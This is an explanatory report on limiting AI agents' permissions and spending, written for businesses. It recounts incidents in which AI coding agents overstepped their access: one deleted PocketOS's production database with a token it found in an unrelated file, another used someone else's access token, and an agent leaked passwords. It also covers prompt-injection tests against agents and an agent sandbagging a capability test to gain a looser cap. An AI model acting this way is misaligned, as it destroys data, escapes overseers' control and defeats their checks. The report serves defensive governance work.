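The simplest rule is to forbid onward delegation. Ibrahim and Li's scheme allows a maximum chain length to be set, and zero means that an agent can't pass on its authority. IMDA likewise recommends that an agent's authority generally be non-transferable. Zero is the right setting for the wholesaler's refund agent because its job is small enough that it doesn't need helpers.

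### Why a limit per payment is not enough

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay $250 ten times a minute. Each payment is within the limit per refund, so without a daily limit the wholesaler would lose $2,500 a minute, or $150,000 an hour. The daily limit of $5,000 stops the payments after 20 payments, or two minutes, and sooner if genuine refunds have already used part of the limit.

The wholesaler's refunds average about $3,950 a day, roughly $1,050 below the $5,000 daily limit. On a day with 84 claims instead of the usual 66, the total would exceed the limit and the last claims would wait for a clerk.

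If a $5,000 daily refund limit resets at midnight, a fault that begins at 11:58 p.m. can pay out $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 just after, or $10,000 in four minutes. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours prevents this. The software must also deduct each refund from the allowance before it sends the money. Otherwise, if it processes two refunds at the same moment, it might approve both against the last $250.

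A fault that loses money slowly can stay under the daily limit. If false refunds use up the spare $1,050 every day, the wholesaler loses about $31,500 in a month without triggering the limit. A monthly limit or a limit per customer would reduce such losses, but someone still has to check what the agent is paying for.

Published tools don't always track the total of an agent's payments. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of what an agent may do that software checks before each action. The example passport allows $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a day, but the example refund rule tests only the single payment's amount, currency and reason code. Uchibeke acknowledges that the system judges each action separately, so many small permitted transfers could together exceed a limit on the total. A draft of the next version adds running totals.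 A buyer of such software should make 21 test payments of $250 and see whether the last one fails.

### Limits in software and instructions in a prompt

The wholesaler could put its $250 limit in the agent's prompt, the written instructions that the AI model reads before it starts work, or in the program that passes refunds to the payment provider. The prompt is less reliable because a model can misread an instruction, lose track of it in a long conversation or accept a customer's argument for an exception. Because the model receives both its instructions and customers' messages as text, an attacker can also plant commands in a message or document, which security researchers call prompt injection.

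*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using FORGE, software that records what an agent has read and done and checks each action against written rules before allowing it. In one test, a document contained a fake demand for a compliance audit. An agent whose prompt told it not to leak secrets emailed confidential merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE's rules in place, it leaked nothing in five trials. The test was small and used a fairly weak model, GPT-4.1-mini. In a much larger set of attacks on GPT-4o, another older model, adding FORGE to a defence that repeated the user's request cut the attacks' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

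The customer service results bear more directly on refunds. Palumbo and colleagues turned the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into enforced rules, including one that tracked each order's original payment method. The agents had the full policy in their prompts whether or not the rules were enforced. With enforcement, task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked an action, apparently because the agent received an explanation and tried again correctly. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with enforcement.

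Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the enforcement software, tested it on people who tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. In about a quarter of attempts the model never tried to make the transfer, so its training gave some protection. Under the strictest policy, which Uchibeke describes as giving the agent no capabilities and a $0 limit, none of 879 attempts succeeded. This shows that persuading the model doesn't change the rule, but not how well a working limit of $250 would separate good refunds from bad ones.

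Enforcement also depends on where the rule is stored. *aiAuthZ* keeps the policy and the secret keys on a separate system that the agent can't edit. If the agent has a second route to the money, such as a bank password in a file it can read, the limit on the first route protects very little. If the checking program fails, payments should stop until someone repairs it.

### Where fixed rules fail

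Some fixed rules fail because they leave out a condition. Kaul and colleagues point out that a refund within an agent's limit might still need a manager's approval or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. A programmer can write rules for both conditions once someone identifies them. Palumbo and colleagues stress that FORGE can't supply a condition missing from its policy. They also used an AI model to translate written policies into formal rules, and they warn that the translation can drop a clause or invent one, so a person should check it.

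Other judgements cannot be reduced to rules, such as whether a photograph shows a broken wine glass, whether a complaint sounds like ten earlier ones from different accounts, or whether an email to a supplier promises more than the buyer intended. IMDA prefers fixed safeguards for higher-risk actions, but accepts that model-based checks can work best where a risk takes many forms, as harmful content does.

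A model-based check can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to fool both it and the agent. The wholesaler should therefore let the check block a refund or send it to a clerk, but never raise a limit. Even if the photograph looks convincing, the refund can't exceed $250, but the check can hold a $60 refund if the photograph looks like a picture from a catalogue.

### Terminal 3, OCBC and MSD

IMDA's framework describes three companies' designs, which set the permission boundary in different places. The accounts come from the companies and include no figures on errors or losses.

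Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that covers only that month. The credential sets which employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, the expense caps and categories, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a declared margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same hardware holds the salaries and account numbers, so the agent receives only reference codes and can't reveal the actual figures.

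Declaring a new ceiling each month keeps it close to the real payroll. If the wholesaler paid $200,000 in base salaries and allowed a 5% margin, a fault could send out at most $10,000 more than base pay. The ceiling alone wouldn't catch a run that paid one driver too much and another too little, since the total would look normal. It also depends on the director declaring the right figure, so a second person from finance should probably confirm it.

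OCBC, a Singapore bank, limits its AI agents by type of action instead of by amount. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to draft memos on how clients acquired their wealth. The agents extract figures from tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft and check the text. Only a predefined workflow can start them, and they have no authority over whether the bank accepts a client. In the wholesaler's table, these would be read and propose permissions.

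A reviewer who sees only the finished memo could approve it without noticing that an agent misread a dividend statement. OCBC reduces this risk by having people review the assessment of the financial documents as well as the final memo, so they can catch a wrong figure before it reaches the memo.

By default, the drug company MSD confines a vendor's agent to that vendor's own products, because the vendor has probably tested it there but may not have tested actions that affect other companies' products. Under the same rule, an agent in the wholesaler's accounting program could sort invoices but couldn't email suppliers or edit stock counts.

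Confining an agent to one product limits where it can act, but not how much damage it can do there. If the accounting program can pay suppliers, its agent still needs a limit on payment amounts. Limits are also harder to enforce once agents from different companies deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs from those that several share and from the open internet. In each successive setting, the organisation that deployed the agent is unable to apply more of the necessary controls itself. The wholesaler can cap what its ordering agent spends, but it can't set limits for a supplier's sales agent.

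### Permissions that change with the task

A fixed permission has to cover everything an agent might need, so it is usually too broad for the task at hand. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one software project. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access key gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach.

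*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could choose permissions separately for each task. The experiment used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. A small AI model read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. The agent received only the predicted permissions that were also within its department's maximum permissions.

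Noyan measured how much unnecessary exposure each step removed, counting the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure that would exist if every agent had every permission. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but that figure counts the removal of needed permissions as a gain, and 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The system therefore failed the standard for practical use that Noyan had set before the experiment, which required this share to be below 10%. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at comparable settings. Either model could also grant too much if an attacker altered the task description.

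Zhu and Wang (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. Their system issues a short-lived certificate for each request, which can narrow the standing policy but never exceed it. In 306 end-to-end trials, no unsafe action went through. The system did accept some unsafe drafts, and eliminating those made it substantially less useful.

Parkinson and colleagues propose expanding an agent's permissions temporarily. The agent starts with a small baseline and can gain more access for a limited time, within limits its owner has set. Each temporary permission draws on a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent sees these weights while it plans, so it can choose an approach that uses less of the budget or give back access it no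 longer needs. A separate program enforces the budget, because an agent has no inherent reason to conserve it.

An agent cannot buy certain combinations of permissions at any price. One rule forbids an agent to have all three of these in a single session: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. The price multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent has already had. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two, and it would be infinite with all three. Giving a permission back doesn't reset φ, since the agent may retain what it read.

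Taken literally, this rule would forbid the wholesaler's refund agent, which reads strangers' messages, sees customers' records and pays out money. The wholesaler could have a clerk release every payment, but would then lose most of the benefit. Restricting refunds to the original payment method seems a better way to limit the risk of theft, because the agent's only outgoing channel leads back to the person who paid. That restriction would not be enough if the agent could also send emails freely. The proposal has no test results so far, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work in practice.

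### Do tight limits remove the benefit of automation?

One objection to permission limits is that a company gains little by replacing clerks with an agent that has to stop and ask all day. There is good evidence that limits can interfere this much with an agent's work. In the general office and banking tasks that Palumbo and colleagues used for their large set of attacks, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks without FORGE and 62.5% with their preferred rules. If Noyan's 21% applied to the wholesaler, about 14 of its 66 daily claims would stall.

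Overly tight limits can also make a company less safe. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. A clerk overloaded with requests might also approve nearly all of them, or ask IT for a broader permission to stop them.

In the customer service results, by contrast, enforcement slightly raised the share of tasks completed. The results probably differ because the shop and airline had detailed policies to enforce, while the office tasks varied too much for prewritten rules to anticipate. This favours tight limits on narrow, repetitive work such as refunds. For open-ended work, the wholesaler might do better to let the agent read and draft freely, and to restrict only what it can change or pay.

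Dayos, a business software company described in IMDA's framework, says it divides its internal IT requests in this way. Its agent handles 60% of them, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos says replacing its old ticketing system with the agent saved $121,000 a year in licences, but it gives no error rate.

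*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. The wholesaler can easily count wrongful refusals by recording every refund the software blocks and what the clerk then decides. If clerks pay nearly all the claims blocked for one reason, such as a second refund on the same item when a replacement also arrived broken, the committee can change the field that blocks those claims without changing the $250 and $5,000 limits.

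## The difference between granted authority and actual access

Granted authority is what the business has decided an AI system may do, and actual access is what the system can technically do with the credentials and tools available to it. The wholesaler's committee has authorised its refund agent to read a few records and pay refunds of up to $250. If IT runs the agent under a clerk's login, the agent can also do everything else that login allows, which might include changing customers' addresses or issuing a $1,000 credit.

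An agent's actual access includes any credential it can find, such as a password in a file it can open, even if nobody meant the agent to have it. Access can also be narrower than granted authority, as when software blocks an action the business has approved. Somebody usually complains about that within a day, but people rarely complain about having too much access, so excess access can last for years.

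### Why access exceeds authority

The quickest way to connect an agent to a program is to let it use an employee's login. The company gave the employee broad access because it trusted her judgement and could hold her responsible, and neither reason applies to the agent.

A token is a string of characters that works like a key, so a service lets in any program that presents it. Its owner tends to think of it in terms of the job they created it for, but the service checks only the token's permissions, which may be much broader than that job requires.

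Access also accumulates because nobody removes it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers in most organisations give service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people) long-lived credentials, write those credentials into configuration files and attach permanent permissions that nobody reviews. A payroll script does the same thing every night and would never touch a forgotten permission, but an agent might, because it chooses its actions as it runs, from inputs its developer never saw.

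Finally, the job roles recorded in a company's software may not match the people who really make the decisions.

### Formal roles and real decisions

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that a company's organisation chart, vocabulary, procedures, software and daily practice each contain their own version of who may decide what. Different teams maintain these versions, which become inconsistent over time.

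Shariff's example is a consumer goods company in which a regional director must approve any discount above 10% of the list price. A new director has just taken over, but salespeople still bring difficult cases to her predecessor, who no longer has formal authority over prices. The sales software still lists the predecessor as the approver, so it blocks the new director's approvals. In urgent cases, staff get approval by phone or email and fill in the system afterwards. Shariff says the example is constructed, so it can illustrate the problem but not show how common it is.

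Even the 10% limit can be ambiguous. In the example, the sales department measures discounts against the list price, while finance measures them against the invoice price after standard terms. Suppose an item lists at $100 and standard terms reduce it to $90. A further discount of $9.50 is 9.5% by the sales department's method and about 10.6% by finance's, so the departments disagree about whether the director needs to approve it.

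Employees cope with such mismatches because they know whom to ask. An agent that relies on the software's list of roles would treat the predecessor as the approver, with no indication that the list is wrong.

Shariff proposes measuring the gap between documented and practised authority with a score called the DNA-Coefficient, based on decision records, communication patterns and interviews. Nobody has validated the score yet. It also doesn't show whether a company should change the documented authority or the practice. If salespeople consult the predecessor because he or she is better at pricing, the company might give the authority back, but if they are avoiding a stricter boss, it should tell them to stop. Shariff goes too far in claiming that an agent can't perceive informal authority at all, since an agent that reads the sales team's email could work out whom they consult. But those email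 patterns would be a poor basis for approvals, because employees could gain power over the agent just by getting themselves copied in.

Shariff is more persuasive on who controls the agent's own settings. Whoever sets an agent's objective, its permissions and the records it consults about its authority has power that organisation charts don't show. An IT employee at the wholesaler who edits the list of approvers can change who approves large refunds, even though he has no authority over refunds. Shariff recommends an independent audit of this power. The wholesaler's outside accountant could do it by comparing the list of approvers with the committee's decisions a few times a year.

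### Kiro and the AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they spend on cloud computing. Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved, but the Financial Times and Amazon disagree about what caused the outage.

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had allowed Kiro, the AWS coding tool, to make certain changes. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Employees described another outage involving a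 different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and a senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a named bundle of permissions). It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon had also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that AI tools were involved by coincidence, and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so part of the dispute is about which division it belonged to.

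The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound. In both, the engineer's permissions allowed more than they should have. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its length or address whether Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, then Amazon's "misconfigured role" connects the two accounts, because the engineer had broader permissions than the company expected and the agent used them.

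Kiro asks before acting by default, but this doesn't replace a narrower role. Users configure which actions Kiro can take, so the default stops only changes that the user wouldn't have allowed. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on, so a colleague now has to agree whatever the engineer's role permits.

### The retail outages of March 2026

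Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a trend of incidents. In the same note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

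Amazon disputes the reported sign-off rule, denying that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. By its account, no incident involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a broader measure, a 90-day "reset" that requires engineers to get two reviews before changing any of about 335 critical systems.

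If Amazon's account is right, revoking the AI tool's credentials would not have prevented the incident, because the engineer used their own access to act on the tool's mistaken advice. Amazon concedes that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, so limiting people's access also limits the damage from AI advice. A senior engineer who has to sign off might also catch the error, but only if they check the advice.

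### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of its live database to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

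1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
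4. It sent Railway a single deletion command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On the Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

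Crane published his post before the data was recovered, so its account of three months of lost data is out of date. Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer recovered everything. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the recovery and said it happened within 30 minutes of the chief executive stepping in. The remaining harm was a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers.

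Railway independently confirms that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, without having been told to delete a database. The nine seconds, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose come from Crane's account, as do the written rules that he says forbade destructive actions and the "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what led to it, because the model composes the explanation in answer to the question. But if Crane quotes the agent accurately, the confession suggests that the rules were in its instructions and failed to stop it.

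Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists three levels of token, each narrower than the last, for an account, a workspace or a single project. Outside apps use a separate method, with permissions that the user grants. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process made that the easiest choice. An outside programmer writing for The Daily WTF created a project token as an experiment, and Railway offered no way to narrow it and no warning about what it could do.

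A narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes the three levels as limits on where a token works, and he mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps. A token confined to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's data. PocketOS needed a token that could only edit domains.

### Was it an access failure or an AI failure?

Amazon described the Kiro outage as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and one could say the same about PocketOS. The argument is that the AI is not to blame, because narrower access would have prevented the damage and a person or an ordinary program with the same access could have caused it.

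The claim about narrower access holds in both cases. An agent can't delete an environment if its role doesn't permit deletion, whatever it decides. A person could also have done the same damage, and people with excessive permissions deleted databases long before AI agents existed.

An accident can have more than one cause, so the conclusion still doesn't follow. At PocketOS, the broad token had caused no reported harm until an agent went looking for a token, and the agent's plan would have failed if it hadn't found one. Removing either cause would have prevented the deletion. A person could have done the same thing, but that doesn't show how likely it was. Someone who created a token to manage domains would probably not use it to fix a login problem in staging, and would know that production was separate.

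Suppose 1% of the wholesaler's 24,000 yearly refund requests, or 240, run into an obstacle such as an expired login or a missing record. A clerk who meets one phones IT. If an agent instead looks for a way around 2% of them, it will search for other access about five times a year, and each search could find a credential that the wholesaler has left unsecured. A broad credential that was safe for years because no employee looked for it can therefore become dangerous as soon as the wholesaler deploys an agent.

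Speed makes this worse because nobody can intervene in nine seconds. Abdelwahab observes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and that after a mistake it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of improvising comes from the model as well as the setup. Anthropic warned in its February 2026 documentation for Opus 4.6 that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. A video summary by Papirus, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, describes a case from Anthropic's internal testing in which the model had to submit a code change but wasn't logged in, so it found and used another person's access token. In November, Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, described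 a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, so it read every configuration file on the computer and leaked live passwords.

These anecdotes about coding agents don't show how often agents take harmful actions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful actions per thousand tasks for agents and for engineers with the same permissions, and neither Amazon nor its critics have supplied those figures.

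The term "access failure" still helps a business decide what to fix, since the wholesaler can narrow a credential right away but can't retrain Claude. However, it is a poor guide to how much access is safe. A company that takes it literally might give an agent the same role as a trusted engineer, as AWS reportedly did, because that role has never caused trouble before. The term also understates the developer's responsibility, because a model that stopped and asked when its credential failed would have left PocketOS's data alone.

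### An identity and an owner for each agent

Every agent should have its own identity rather than use a person's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique, verifiable identifiers, with credentials that expire, list what the agent may do, and can't be passed on by the agent. These identifiers let others check which agent they are dealing with, trace its actions afterwards, and intervene when it goes wrong. If the refund agent pays a false claim using a clerk's login, the payment log will show that the clerk paid it, and IT can't block the agent without also blocking the clerk.

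An agent's identity should also name a person responsible for the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner, so that an auditor can trace each action to that owner. But owners change jobs, and agents can outlast the session in which they were authorised. Under the Singapore Consensus, organisations should decide in advance whether credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation. For the wholesaler, expiry is the safest default, because the new manager must then decide whether to keep the agent.

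Credentials should be short-lived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving an agent a proof of identity that lasts only minutes and that software renews automatically. A domain token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time PocketOS's agent found it. Some systems also tie a token to a secret key that must sign each use, so a copied token is useless without the key. This helps against a thief who intercepts the token, but much less if the agent finds the key on the same computer.

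Keeping credentials away from the agent altogether deals with improvising more directly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks that an agent's grant covers the requested operation, and then carries it out. The agent has no credentials to misuse or leak, but the custodian becomes a valuable target.

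All of this needs a central record. The wholesaler's register already lists each system's credentials and limits. It should also state what each credential can technically do, according to the service that issued it, next to what the committee approved. For the token at PocketOS, the two entries would have been "everything in the account" and "add and remove domains". *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking the record automatically. Just before an agent acts, software would look up its authority in the same record that governs employees, then issue a single-use credential. Somebody still has to keep that record up to date, which nobody had done in Shariff's example.

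### Trying forbidden actions

A record of what a credential should allow can be wrong, as PocketOS found, so someone has to try the forbidden actions and confirm that they fail. The tester should send commands directly with the agent's credential, so that if the database rejects them, the result doesn't depend on the model's behavior. If the tester instead asks the agent to delete an order and it declines, the test shows only that the model declined on that occasion.

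The wholesaler might start with these tests:

| Attempt | What should happen | What a failed test would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Use the refund agent's credential to change a stock count | The warehouse database refuses | The agent has inherited a clerk's permissions |
| Use the same credential to delete a dummy order, on screen and by direct command | Both routes refuse | A limit that exists on only one route |
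| Search every file the agent can open for passwords and tokens | The search finds none | Credentials that nobody meant the agent to have |
| Log in with the credential from last year's trial | The payment provider refuses | Access that nobody removed |
| Submit a $600 refund and see who receives the request | It reaches the manager who now holds the job | An outdated list of roles |

Testing both routes is important because Railway had a good safeguard on only one. Users could undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard within 48 hours, and another engineering post by Abdelwahab shows delayed deletion as the default in the code. The agent used an older direct route that deleted the volume immediately. When Crane reported the loss, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't have been possible and that the company had tests for it. Evidently those tests didn't cover the older route.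 Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

A test of a forbidden action, such as deleting live stock records, may succeed, so the tester should limit the possible damage by using dummy records, a copy of the database or a payment of $1.

The wholesaler should repeat the tests whenever the agent gets a new tool or a connected service changes its software. The Singapore Consensus also recommends that companies recheck an agent's credentials when the underlying model changes. A new model has the same technical permissions as the old one, but it may be better at finding a forgotten token. Testing can't cover every action, so the wholesaler should begin with those that are hardest to reverse. It should also cancel any credential whose full powers nobody can explain.

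## How to set spending limits and approval thresholds

Once an agent's credentials match what the committee approved, the committee still has to set a spending cap and an approval threshold. The cap is the most the agent may commit on its own. The approval threshold determines which decisions, by size or kind, must wait for someone else's consent. A company can use one figure for both, but they address different problems. A cap helps against an agent that consistently errs in one direction, such as ordering too much, while an approval threshold helps against occasional mistakes that a reviewer could catch.

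### Why cap an agent that knows more than the company?

The wholesaler's ordering agent reads more sales and delivery records than any manager has time for, so it often has a better idea of how much to order. It may also tend to order too much, perhaps because its developers penalised it for running out of stock but not for overstocking. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, describe this trade-off. Giving the agent more freedom makes more use of what it knows but also increases the effect of its bias.

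Economists call this the delegation problem. In their papers, an "agent" is anyone who decides on another's behalf, usually an employee or a regulated firm. Bengt Holmström first analysed the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his approach, the company can't tell which decision is right and doesn't pay the agent according to its choices. It can only set which decisions are permitted and let the agent choose among them.

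That set could have gaps, but *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Holmström, quoted in *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015), argues that simple ranges are also practical because a company needs little information or monitoring to enforce them.

### Working out the best cap

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out Holmström's simplest case. For the wholesaler, t is the right order size as a fraction of $10,000, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows t but prefers to order t + b, where b is its bias. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and t, so an error of $2,000 is four times as bad as an error of $1,000.

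With a cap of c, the agent orders t + b if that is below c, and otherwise orders c.

- If t is less than c − b, the cap has no effect and the loss is b². This happens with probability c − b, so it adds b²(c − b) to the expected loss.
- If t is greater than c − b, the agent orders c and the loss is (c − t)². Integrating this from t = c − b to t = 1 gives ((1 − c)³ + b³)/3.

The expected loss is therefore:

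b²(c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³)/3

As the cap c rises, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. That is the best cap as long as the bias b is below one half. If the bias is larger, the company does best to ignore the agent's information and order the same mid-range amount every time.

If the agent orders $2,000 too much, b is 0.2 and the best cap is 0.8, or $8,000. The last column below is the square root of the expected loss, converted to dollars.

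| Rule | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent orders freely | 0.040 | $2,000 |
| Agent orders up to $8,000 | 0.029 | about $1,710 |
| Company always orders $5,000 | 0.083 | about $2,890 |

The $8,000 cap takes effect whenever the right order is above $6,000. Right orders in that range average $8,000, so no other single figure would fit them better. The cap removes only about a quarter of the loss, because the agent still over-orders by $2,000 whenever the right order is below $6,000. It also leaves the wholesaler $2,000 short when the right order is $10,000. Even so, a biased agent with no cap does much better than a fixed order, so refusing to delegate because an agent is biased may cost a company more than delegating.

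The wholesaler probably doesn't know the agent's bias exactly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same model to an AI system whose bias is uncertain. If every possible bias is upward and no larger than the resulting cap, the best cap is 1 − √(m² + v), where m is the mean of the bias and v is the variance. If the agent is equally likely to over-order by $1,000 or $3,000, the average bias is still $2,000, but the best cap falls to about $7,760.

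In this setting, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the company can't improve on a single cap by asking the agent how biased it is and adjusting the cap to its answer, because a heavily biased agent would give whichever answer got it a looser cap. Testing an agent's capability can help only if more capable agents tend to be less biased. If they tend to be more biased, a capable agent could get a looser cap by deliberately doing badly on the test.

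### Where the simple model fails

If the agent always orders $2,000 too much, the wholesaler could avoid the loss by subtracting $2,000 from every order. Holmström's agent is a person, who would notice and start asking for more. An AI agent that sees its orders cut might do the same, but one that never sees the final order can't. The wholesaler should therefore try to correct the bias first, and use a cap for whatever it can't correct.

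Real order sizes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right order is $4,000 half the time and $9,000 the other half, and the agent always wants to order $1,000 more than that. The best cap, $9,000, still lets it order $5,000 when $4,000 is right. If the company permits only two order sizes, $4,000 and $9,000, the agent picks the right one every time, since $5,000 is closer to $4,000 than to $9,000. Anesi and Seidmann similarly find that gaps in the permitted range can help when only a few sizes are ever right, as with goods that a supplier sells by the pallet.

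Jia also considers a company that knows only the average size of the right order. For that company, drawing the cap at random from a suitable range gives a better worst-case result than any fixed cap. But few companies would want to justify a random spending limit to their auditors, and Jia acknowledges that legal caps are rarely set by literal lottery.

Another assumption is that the agent already knows the right order size. If finding it takes effort, Ball and Gao (2023) show that the best rule combines a cap with a ban on decisions close to the one the agent would have favoured before looking. An agent that can't place its usual order has a reason to find out whether a larger or smaller one is right. With software, the wholesaler can more simply block any order that the agent places without first reading the stock record.

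Squared error penalizes a shortage and a surplus of the same size equally. Napkins keep for years, so running out is probably worse than overstocking, and the cap should be higher. With fresh fish, though, the surplus gets thrown away. The formula also needs a steady bias, which an agent that occasionally makes up a stock figure doesn't have. A cap limits the damage from such an error, but the calculation doesn't help in choosing between $8,000 and $6,000.

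Finally, the model forbids orders above the cap, but a real company can let the agent request approval for them. Amador and Bagwell analyse exceptions that require paperwork whose only effect is to discourage requests, and identify conditions under which a plain cap is still best. The wholesaler has more reason to allow exceptions, because a purchasing manager who reviews a $9,000 order might also notice that it is wrong. It can let the agent place orders of up to $8,000 alone and send anything larger to the manager.

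### What happens when the approver has no time

Sending orders to a manager for approval gives her the right to decide, but not necessarily effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first formal authority and the second real authority. If the manager knows little about a proposal and wants roughly the same thing as the proposer, she does best to approve it because her own guess would probably be worse, which leaves real authority with the proposer.

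In their model, the manager learns enough to judge a proposal with probability E, and the agent is well informed with probability e. The agent's favourite option is worth a fraction α of the best option's value to the company. Leaving aside the cost of the manager's effort, the company on average gets this share of the best possible value:

E + (1 − E) × e × α

Suppose the agent is well informed 90% of the time and α is 0.8. With no review, the company gets 72% of the best possible value. The purchasing manager has an hour a day for reviews. If she gets four orders, she can spend 15 minutes on each and might learn enough to judge 80% of them, which raises the share to about 94%. If she gets 30 orders, she has two minutes for each and might be able to judge only 5%, which raises the share to only about 73%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how requiring approval for small orders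 can leave a manager too little time to control the largest ones.

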